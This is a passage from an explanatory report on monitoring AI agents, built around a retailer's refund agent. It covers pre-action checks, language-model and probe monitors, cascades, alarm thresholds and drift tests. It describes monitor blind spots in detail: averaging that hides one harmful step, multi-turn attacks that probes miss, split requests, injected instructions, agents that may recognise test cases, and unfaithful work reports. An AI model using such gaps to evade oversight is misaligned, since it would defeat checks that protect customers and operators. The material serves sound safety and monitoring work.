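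Ferrando proves that checks before an action can prevent every forbidden effect, but only under strict conditions. Every effect must pass through the checkpoint, decisions must happen one at a time, the monitor must catch every violation, and a rejection must stop the action. A second payment tool that bypasses the monitor would break the guarantee, as would a monitor that "fails open", meaning it allows actions when it crashes or takes too long. A monitor that "fails closed" blocks them instead. The retailer could have its monitor fail closed for payments, which would delay them, and fail open for looking up delivery dates.

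During a run, the monitor can pause the agent when several actions form a pattern, such as 30 refunds to one address in an hour or the same blocked request 20 times. A pause limits further damage without discarding the work so far, but it doesn't reverse refunds already paid, and it keeps other customers waiting. Pausing after a pattern appears suits actions that are harmless individually or easy to reverse.

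After a run, the monitor has more evidence, including the ledger and perhaps the outcome, and it can log a problem, alert staff or start a repair. Rolling back means restoring an earlier state, which works for an order wrongly marked "closed". It doesn't recover money that has left the company or undo a promise already made to a customer. In those cases, the retailer can only compensate with a new action, such as sending a correction or asking for the money back, and the customer may refuse. AgenticRV's design allows for compensation, but Ferrando's experiments tested only blocking and allowing.

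The retailer can sometimes make an action easier to undo by delaying its final step. If the refund agent queued payments until the next morning, a nightly check could compare the day's refunds with the order records and cancel any incorrect ones before the money was sent. Customers would wait a day longer, so the retailer might pay small, routine refunds immediately and queue the rest.

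## Language models and activation probes as monitors

No fixed rule stopped the $80 refund for the worn coat, because catching it takes a judgement about the evidence. Staff can't make that judgement for 6,000 cases a month, but a second language model can. Another option, which costs less to run, is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the agent's own model. Both can judge cases that no rule covers, but unlike a fixed rule, they can give the wrong answer even when the records are complete and accurate.

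### What the monitor receives and returns

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by its view (the part of the trajectory it receives), its cadence (how often it gives a judgement) and its scoring. The scoring turns each view into a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in this paper, and the monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold. For the refund agent, the view could contain the claim, the photograph, the order record and the proposed payment. The monitor's prompt would add the returns policy and ask how strongly the evidence suggests that the refund breaks it. Scores vary between attempts, so Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores for most models.

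A long trajectory has to be split into segments for the monitor to score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls this chunking and suggests dividing a transcript by type of content, such as tool calls only, or by moment, such as one interaction and the context around it. The segment scores then have to be combined. If 19 harmless segments score 1 and one harmful segment scores 9, the average is 1.4 and the maximum is 9. With 399 harmless segments, the average drops to 1.02, so averaging hides a single bad step in a long run.

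Taking the maximum instead produces more false alarms as runs get longer. If a harmless segment has a 0.1% chance of scoring 9 or more, and the chances are independent, a run of 20 segments has a 2% chance of a false alarm and a run of 400 has a 33% chance. Neither the average nor the maximum helps when the evidence is spread across segments. Five refunds to one household might each score 3, because each is only slightly odd, and both the average and the maximum would stay at 3. The monitor can recognise the pattern only if its input includes all five refunds.

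Pramod and colleagues compared several views on about 6,200 simulated conversations, including some where a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and others where a tool result contained a malicious instruction. The table gives results for Gemma 4 26B as the monitor, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. A flag counts as timely if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the point when the harm is complete.

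| What the monitor received and judged | Split requests: flagged | Split requests: timely | Malicious instructions: flagged | Malicious instructions: timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Full history; the intent of the conversation | 96% | 17% | Over the 10% limit | Over the 10% limit |
| Full history; the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
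| Exact quotations from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The history clearly helped, but what the monitor judged mattered as much. When it judged the whole conversation, its false alarm rate on the malicious instructions was at least 63%. The harmless versions still contained the instruction, which the agent had refused, so the monitor was probably reacting to the text instead of the agent's actions. A customer's furious demand for an ineligible refund could mislead the retailer's monitor in the same way, even if the agent politely declined. Judging actions reduced this problem, but with most models, action-based monitors still flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step.

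Almost all the mistimed flags on split requests came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The timing figures also look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same data. The conversations were synthetic and involved deliberate misuse, so the percentages don't apply to honest mistakes.

Monitors that see the agent's reasoning usually do better, as OpenAI's tests showed, but sincere reasoning from a false premise can also make a bad refund look sound. The retailer could try an untested arrangement that scores each refund's risk twice, first from the action and the records and then with the reasoning added, and have staff review cases where the reasoning sharply lowered the score.

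### Telling the monitor what to check

A model given only a general instruction to look for problems misses much of what it could detect. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had nine models judge short conversations in which an assistant told a user a stored personal detail, such as a delivery address. In half of the conversations, the detail belonged to someone else. Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of these violations detected and the share of harmless cases cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

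No monitor that receives only the conversation can have a balanced accuracy above

1/2 + TV/2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the conversations with and without a leak differ statistically, from 0 to 1. If the assistant states another customer's address and it looks as plausible as the right one, TV is 0 and even a perfect reader can only guess. If it gives the delivery address as "O+", a blood type, TV is 1 and the error is in plain sight.

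The models scored at chance in the first situation, which was the best possible result. In the second, they averaged only 60.9%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value suited the field scored 100%. Telling the models to make that check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8% in a direct comparison. More capable models did not do detectably better, but newer models have since replaced all nine of those tested, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

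Xu also gave the monitor the correct stored value. The models averaged 68.2% without a procedure for using it, but all six models tested with an explicit rule to compare the two values scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra needed similar help to find unfaithful work reports, as described earlier. The retailer's monitor should therefore receive the order record and specific questions, such as "Is the purchase date within 30 days of the request?" and "Does the photograph show a tear or worn fabric?" A program can answer the first question with less computation.

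A monitor that works from a list of questions can find only the problems that somebody has described. *Hodoscope* (2026) instead summarises agents' actions into types of behaviour and points people to the surprising ones, without needing a description of the fault. It could draw attention to a new habit, such as the refund agent skipping photographs, and staff could then add a question about it to the list.

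### Long trajectories

Monitors become less accurate as trajectories get longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge each step of a tool-using agent's work. On the longest quarter of trajectories, accuracy at judging steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The judging models often overlooked small factual errors and policy violations inside long texts. They also missed faults in the agent's logic, such as repeating a failed action without changing anything.

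*DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing a failure to the step that caused it, found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Part of that fall is unavoidable because a longer run has more steps to choose from. *DeFA* did better than the methods it was compared with at every length, but it still missed the exact step in most of the longer runs, so someone investigating a 100-step refund case should treat a model's diagnosis as a suggestion about where to start.

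Language models have difficulty with evidence that builds up gradually, even when the length of the text isn't a problem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 sequences of actions whose early steps look acceptable individually but prepare for an unethical action. Models that received only the early steps struggled to predict the outcome, and they did worse in reasoning mode. But in *AgentProcessBench*, Gemini held up better on long trajectories with thinking turned on, so more reasoning doesn't reliably help or hurt.

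Summarising the trajectory first would shorten the text the monitor reads, but the summary can drop evidence, just as agents' summaries dropped rules in Chen's experiments. It could reduce "the customer sent a photograph of worn fabric" to "the customer sent a photograph". The last row of the table above shows a safer method, in which one call to the model extracts exact quotations and a second call scores them. This method gave the best timing on split requests, but it needs two calls per message. The extractor can still leave out a passage, but a program can catch altered quotations by checking that each one appears in the log.

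For the retailer, the natural segment is a single case, because the policy applies to a case and a whole month would be too long for one view. A running total in the ledger is better suited to tracking patterns that span cases, such as repeated refunds to a household. When a total looks odd, a program can put the relevant cases into one view for the model.

### A copy of the agent's model or a different one

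A monitor that uses a copy of the agent's model is easy to set up and as capable as the agent, but it is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges built from the same Qwen model that differed only in their training seed. The average between different models was 0.24, so using a different model helps, but its errors are still far from independent of the agent's.

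*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points after controlling for other factors. More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, even when they came from different developers.

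These overlaps distort a model's judgement of other models' work. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because they marked shared errors as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark other models' answers and found that every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

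To measure resemblance, Goel and colleagues built on a formula that removes agreement due to chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the refund agent and its monitor each decide 90% of cases correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they would agree in 82%. If they actually agree in 94%, the similarity score k is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Both are then wrong in 7% of cases instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues' version of k also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the models' probabilities. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability.

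A weaker model may be good enough for simple judgements. In *AutoRAS* (2026), people labelled 100 short runs for nine types of failure. GPT-4o mini matched 94.9% of the labels for $0.31, and GPT-5.4 matched 96.4% for $4.89. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched 96.2% for $0.17, so price was a poor predictor of accuracy. These figures may overstate how well the models detect failures, because a monitor that always answers "no failure" also scores well if most types of failure are rare. The runs came from exam and maths questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would monitor 60-step refund cases.

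Most of this research on shared errors tested what models know, without giving the judge extra records. A monitor that can read the payment ledger can correct an agent that never checked it, even if the two are the same model. The choice of model matters most when the monitor has to interpret evidence, such as deciding whether a frayed seam counts as damage. Before choosing, the retailer could collect refunds that staff have found to be wrong and compare how many each candidate model flags at the same false alarm rate.

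### One monitor or several

Long before language models, engineers hoped that independently written versions of a program would rarely fail together. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input only once in a million runs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing them with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

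The researchers ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with a heavily tested reference program. Of the 27, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and some inputs caused eight programs to fail. Knight and Leveson had suspected that failures would overlap, because people find the same parts of a problem hard. Ganssle, an embedded-systems writer, quotes their conclusion that independence could be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

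Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment covered one problem and didn't show that extra versions are useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that extra versions can improve reliability even when they don't fail independently.

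Programs written by language models also tend to fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems. Majority voting brought less than half the gain that independence would predict, and no group of models beat the best single model. Combining different models helped most, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more favourable result by Ron and colleagues, in which a vote among three agent-written versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. The two results are compatible because a vote can beat a typical program without beating the best one.

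Panels of model judges also contain fewer independent opinions than members. If n judges have errors that all correlate equally, with correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the effective number of votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.4 between judges, nine judges count as 2.1 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar figure for nine judges using real judgements, and found almost no benefit from using more than five. The average correlation was higher, at 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). With that correlation, three models count as about 1.2 votes.

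Taking a majority vote among models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

The retailer would gain more from monitors that check different things than from several models that answer the same question. One could compare the payment with the ledger, another could examine the photograph, and a third could check the agent's message for promises. Any of them could send a case for review on its own, although their false alarms would add up. But if all three use an outdated returns policy, they will still make the same mistake.

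### How a probe works

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe uses these numbers to estimate whether something is true of the text, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect such requests.

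Training starts with labelled examples. Security experts labelled short prompts as attacks or as legitimate requests that resemble attacks, and the researchers added ordinary traffic and synthetic conversations. They ran each example through the model and saved the activations from a middle layer. The simplest probe has one weight for each activation. For a text of n tokens, with x₁ to xₙ as the lists of activations, w as the list of weights and b as a constant, it computes

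score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model's own weights, until attacks tend to score above zero and harmless prompts below it.

To train a probe to detect wrong refunds, the retailer would have to label past decisions and save the activations from the moment the agent requested each payment. At a 5% error rate, a month would supply about 300 wrong decisions. Staff could label whole cases more quickly, but the labels would be less precise because most steps in a bad case are fine. Suppliers of hosted models don't normally provide access to activations, and the retailer would need to retrain the probe if it switched models.

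Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. The linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, and it scored 86.9 in a test where a probe with 1.4 million parameters scored 88.2. In preliminary comparisons, such probes beat small language models used as monitors. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built probes from a few simple logic gates, so people can read the decision rule. The system kept 97–98% of its normal speed while running 1,000 of them at once. Their average accuracy across 24 tasks was about 80%, which is too low for them to block refunds without a further check.

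There is less evidence on agents. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes can detect mistaken tool calls, and that probes on middle layers also detected types of error absent from their training. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The cognitive companion*, tried both kinds of monitor on small models that got stuck in loops. A language-model monitor reduced repetition by 52–62% and added about 11% to the computation, while a probe added almost nothing. They call the work a feasibility study. A probe may also miss a misreading, since a model that misreads the 30-day rule may process the wrong date just as it would the right one.

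### When the inputs get longer

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, mostly code with a harmful request placed somewhere in it. Both faults of combining scores from the segment example appeared in their results.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
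|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe missed nearly every attack because averaging diluted the harmful passage. Using the highest moving average caught the attacks but raised far more false alarms. The selected probe uses the highest weighted average from any ten-token window, which mostly avoided both problems. Training another probe directly on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Among the language models, the small Flash-Lite failed on long inputs but the larger Flash did not, so a monitor's accuracy on short inputs doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on long ones.

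The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. It also missed far more attacks when requests were worded differently from the training examples.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, say that these findings informed probes now running in Gemini products. The published tests covered only what users send to the model, so they don't show whether a probe can flag an agent partway through a run, which is what the retailer would need.

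### Cascades and their cost

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little computation on every case and a more computationally demanding one only on doubtful cases. It clears cases that the first monitor scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the second monitor. Kramár and colleagues found that passing 8% of prompts from their probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic has used a similar design for its safety classifiers, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

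*StepShield* (2026) gives figures for agents. Its first stage searches each step for fixed text patterns at no significant cost, and its second is a language model that costs $0.0003 per step. The first stage settled 74.2% of steps, leaving 25.8% for the model. If N is the number of steps, a the share passed on and c the model's price per step, the cost is

N × a × c

The refund agent takes about 120,000 steps a month. Having the model judge all of them would cost $36 (120,000 × $0.0003). In the cascade, the model would judge 30,960 steps for $9.29. A retailer wouldn't build a second stage to save $27 a month, but a company whose agents take 100 million steps a month would pay $7,740 instead of $30,000.

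How much of the case the monitor reads can change these figures more than the cascade does. Suppose the $36 covers a monitor that reads only the latest step, and each step adds the same amount of text. A monitor that rereads the whole case at every step would process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps' worth of text per case instead of 20, raising the bill to $378, or about $98 with the cascade if the doubtful steps were spread evenly. For a 100-step case, rereading multiplies the text by about 50. Judging only the steps that make a payment or send a message would avoid most of this rereading.

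A cascade can also miss bad cases that the language model would catch on its own. Suppose the first check clears 10% of bad cases, flags 30% and passes the other 60% to the model, which catches 90% of those it receives. The cascade then catches 30% + 54% = 84% of bad cases, while the model alone would catch 90% if it did equally well on all of them. A text search would clear the $80 refund for the worn coat rather than pass it on, because the amount is small and nothing in the log looks unusual. The retailer could also send the model a random 2% of cleared steps, which in this example would add about 1,780 steps and 53 cents a month.

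## When to raise an alarm and who reviews it

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags 90 of the harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, so staff receive about 10,100 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and the same 90 real ones, so about half would be real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only ten real alarms.

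### How rarity affects alarms

If b is the share of actions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The same monitor's alarms are much more likely to be real when the error is common. If 5% of the retailer's 6,000 monthly refunds are wrong, it flags 270 wrong refunds and 57 correct ones, so 83% of its alarms are real. But if the error happens only six times a month, such as a payment to a stranger's account, it flags five or six real cases and about 60 harmless ones.

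Security engineers met this problem when they built programs to detect break-ins from computer logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produces one million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even a program that detected all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He doubted that any program could reach that rate and still detect most break-ins. He also believed that staff who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if they had time to investigate each one. The same arithmetic applies to detecting any rare event.

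The problem is less visible on benchmarks because a far larger share of their cases are harmful than in real use. If half the actions in a test are harmful, 99% of the first monitor's alarms are real, compared with 0.9% among the million actions. Pramod and colleagues therefore warn that a monitor's F1 score on a benchmark is a poor predictor of its performance once deployed.

### Choosing a threshold

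Reviewing a flagged refund costs money whether or not the flag is right. Suppose a review costs the retailer $4, a wrong refund costs $80, and reviewers catch every wrong refund they look at. If p is the probability that a refund is wrong, a review is worthwhile when p × $80 is more than $4, so when p is above 5%. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong refunds, the threshold doubles to 10%. For a $480 refund and perfect reviewers, the threshold is below 1%. The retailer should therefore use a lower threshold for larger refunds.

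Delay also costs money. If holding a payment for review adds an average of $2 in calls from waiting customers, each flag costs $6 and the threshold for an $80 refund rises to 7.5%. To compare a suspicion score with this threshold, the retailer would first have to check how often past refunds with that score turned out to be wrong, because a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70% chance of error.

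Which monitor is best can depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared language models that judged work with and without a detailed account of how it was done. The account cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. In a sample with equal numbers of correct and flawed items, including the account was worthwhile only if a miss was at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% of items were flawed, as with the retailer's refunds, and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 285 times as bad.

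The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. In *RESCUE* (2026), an alarm made a robot restart its task. One monitor detected 88% of failures, but its false alarm rate was 7.25%, and alarms did more harm than good when that rate was above about 1%. A false alarm does less harm if the agent can carry on. When the monitor in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job, so a mistaken block sets it back by about one retry.

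Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this monitor is a cascade, in which a second stage reviews everything the first one flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, though this was measured on only 52 real cases. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks a person.

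A company that can't put a price on mistakes can set a false alarm budget instead and pick the threshold with the highest detection rate within that budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends this over comparing monitors by discrimination, which averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. The paper also cautions that an overall budget doesn't protect every group. If gift cards make up 5% of cases, a 1% overall false alarm rate could mean 0.5% for coat claims and 10.5% for gift card claims.

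A monitor may raise no alarms because it has no usable threshold within the false alarm budget. If 3% of harmless cases get the maximum score, any threshold that flags anything will have a false alarm rate of at least 3%. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports this problem with a monitor that sorted agents' runs into a few levels of risk. With a 10% budget, 25 of its 48 test runs raised no alarm because too many successful tasks had reached the highest level.

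The false alarm budget also needs a unit, such as a tool call or a case. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe with a nominal 5% false alarm rate per tool call flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes. That rate might be acceptable if each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, but not if each alarm stops the whole episode. The retailer should set its budget per case if an alarm holds up the case.

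### Detecting gradual change

Some problems show only across many actions. If the refund agent breaks a rule in 2% of its decisions during a normal month, one more violation is expected, but a rise to 5% is a reason to raise an alarm. The individual violations would still look the same as before.

To detect the rise, the retailer needs a baseline violation rate, measured over a period when staff checked the agent's work and found it acceptable. Rath uses an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline, which is too few, because an agent with a 2% violation rate has a 67% chance of breaking no rules in 20 decisions. Estimating a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 decisions, or half a month of refunds.

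The cumulative-sum test, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence for a change after every decision. Each decision contributes its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at the higher rate than at the baseline rate. For a rise from 2% to 5%, the contributions are

violation: ln(0.05 / 0.02) = +0.916

clean decision: ln(0.95 / 0.98) = −0.031

The sum starts at zero and never falls below it. When it passes a chosen limit, h, the monitor raises an alarm. A run of decisions might go as follows:

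| Decisions | Contribution | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 clean | None, because the sum is already at zero | 0 |
| 1 violation | +0.916 | 0.92 |
| 10 clean | −0.311 | 0.61 |
| 1 violation | +0.916 | 1.52 |
| 5 clean | −0.155 | 1.37 |
| 1 violation | +0.916 | 2.28 |

About 30 clean decisions cancel one violation, so the sum tends to rise only when violations come more often than about once in 30 decisions. Without the floor at zero, good months would offset later violations. After 1,000 decisions at the baseline rate, the sum would average about −12, and if the agent then got worse, the sum would take some 750 decisions just to return to zero.

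Once the violation rate is 5%, the average contribution per decision is

0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 = 0.0163

With h = 4, the alarm comes after about 250 decisions on average (4 / 0.0163), a little more than one day's refunds. The floor shortens the wait slightly. By then the agent has broken a rule about 12 times, compared with five at the old rate.

### Trading delay for fewer false alarms

Chance alone will sometimes push the sum over the limit. With h = 4 and a steady 2% rate, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 5,700 decisions, or roughly once a month. Raising h to 6 would reduce this to about one in 45,000 decisions, or one every seven or eight months, but the average delay would grow from about 250 decisions to 370. If each extra violation costs $80, those 120 more decisions at the higher violation rate would cost the retailer about $290 each time the agent got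 worse. The retailer can weigh that against the cost of investigating a false alarm every month.

The test works best for the change it was designed for. If the rate rises only to 3%, the sum still tends to fall between violations, and an alarm takes around 900 decisions. A retailer concerned about such a small rise could run a second sum designed for 3%.

Ordinary significance tests raise too many false alarms when repeated constantly. If the retailer tested each day's refunds separately at the 5% level, an agent that hadn't changed would still have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Tests based on betting avoid this. In such a test, you start with an imaginary $1 and bet against the claim that the violation rate is still 2%. Each violation multiplies the money by 2.5 and each clean decision multiplies it by 0.969, the same ratios as before without the logarithm. If the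 claim is true, the bets are fair, so you can't expect to profit whenever you stop, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general rule that stopping at 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α.

A bettor who loses money during months of good behaviour will be slow to notice a later change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by combining bets that start at different times. They build a running score whose expected value at any stopping point is no more than the expected number of observations up to that point. If the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 6,000, false alarms are at least 6,000 decisions apart on average. The guarantee doesn't require a full description of the agent's normal behaviour. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data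 Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that nobody can write such a description for free text, such as the refund agent's messages, though this matters little for counting violations.

The same approach can check a single run as it proceeds. In *E-valuator* (2025), a model scores an agent's work after every step, and the test compares how likely those scores are in failed runs and in successful ones. The strict guarantee requires knowing both likelihoods exactly, but in practice people estimate them from past runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the guarantee then holds only with high probability, depending on the sample.

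### What can look like drift

Any of these tests can raise an alarm because the mix of claims has changed, even if the agent has not. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of coat claims and 9% of gift card claims. If gift cards make up an eighth of all claims, the overall rate is 2%. If they rise to half after Christmas, the rate becomes 5%, even though the agent handles each kind of claim exactly as before. The retailer can prevent this false alarm by keeping a separate sum for each kind of claim, although each sum will then take longer to reach its limit.

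A model update can make an old threshold wrong. *CURA* (2026) set alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the alarms ran on trajectories from a stronger planning model, the false alarm rate tripled. The retailer should record every change of model, tool or policy next to the sum, and measure a new baseline after each one. It should do the same when the monitor is updated, because the sum counts what the monitor flags, and a stricter monitor will make an unchanged agent appear to get worse.

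The cumulative-sum calculation also treats decisions as independent. If the photo service fails for an hour and the agent breaks the same rule in five claims in a row, the sum jumps by 4.58 and passes the limit at once. At a 2% rate, the chance of five independent violations in a row is about three in a billion, but these five share one cause, so they are weak evidence about the agent's general behaviour. The outage still deserves attention, but for the drift test the retailer could count all the violations from one incident as a single observation.

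A baseline that keeps updating can hide a slow decline. If the violation rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point each week, it goes from 2% to 5% in 12 weeks, but a monitor that compares each week with the one before has only a quarter-point difference to detect. A fixed baseline would show the whole rise. However, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, in discussing groups of agents, that a fixed baseline may no longer fit when agents learn or their inputs change. The retailer could keep the baseline fixed unless a person approves a change and gives a written reason.

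Some changes are also harmless, such as an agent starting to write shorter messages, which customers may not mind. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes tests for any change from tests for changes that reduce performance. The second kind would spare staff some pointless investigations, but it requires data on which decisions were wrong, and the retailer may not have this until a returned coat reaches the warehouse weeks later.

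Inserting fixed test cases among the live ones is one way to separate these causes. Pan and colleagues call them sentinel cases and list rising errors on them as a sign of drift. The retailer could add 20 invented claims a day, with known answers and payments that are never sent. Because the mix of these claims never changes, more errors on them would point to the agent or its tools, while more errors on live claims alone would point to a change in the claims. These cases reach the working agent with its full history and notes, whereas the nightly replays described earlier use a test system.

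Sentinel cases are slow, since 250 decisions at 20 a day take more than 12 days. The agent might store notes about a claim it has handled before, or recognise it as a test, so the retailer would have to vary names, dates and wording without changing the right answer. The invented claims also become part of the agent's history, which could affect later decisions.

### Results with language-model agents

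Researchers have only recently applied these tests to language models, with mixed results. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looked for the point within a single answer where a model starts inventing facts. A cumulative sum based on learned signals took an average of 11 to 13 tokens to react, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false alarm rate. These averages exclude invented facts that the detector missed.

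Detecting change across a conversation has proved harder. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced changes at known points and tried many detector settings. In one replay of past sessions with a 5% limit on false alarms, the best setting detected only 6.7% of the changes, hardly better than chance. In another experiment, the conversations meant to stay stable got worse on their own, so there was no sound baseline. Another monitor needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm, but the first change came at turn 34.

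*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses cumulative sums as a first check and calls a language model only when they raise an alarm. This approach would suit the retailer, since updating a sum takes almost no computation and the model could then look for the cause of the alarm.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a drift detector for production agents, but its discrimination score of 0.92 comes from a test on 100 prompts that the detector's developers wrote by hand. Rath's median of 73 interactions before drift became detectable comes from the simulation described earlier. The results from deployed agents, such as Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls, concern alarms on single actions, so they don't show how quickly a monitor would notice an agent getting worse over a month.

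### Reviewers' time and attention

At five minutes each, the 10,100 alarms from the opening example would take about 840 hours to review, or more than nine hours for each real problem. Review capacity therefore limits the false alarm rate a company can handle. If the retailer's staff can review 20 refunds a day out of 200, the monitor can flag no more than 10%. If it flags more, a queue builds up and customers wait longer every day.

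More alarms can also make each review worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests were probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

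Anthropic published these figures to support making the monitor the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't harm their own projects, and those who saw more than 50 requests may have differed from the others. Even so, the refusal rate was only 17% at the start, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans may need changing more often, but people may also read a plan more carefully than their fiftieth request. The retailer could try sending supervisors one complete case instead of five separate payments. For changes to critical systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

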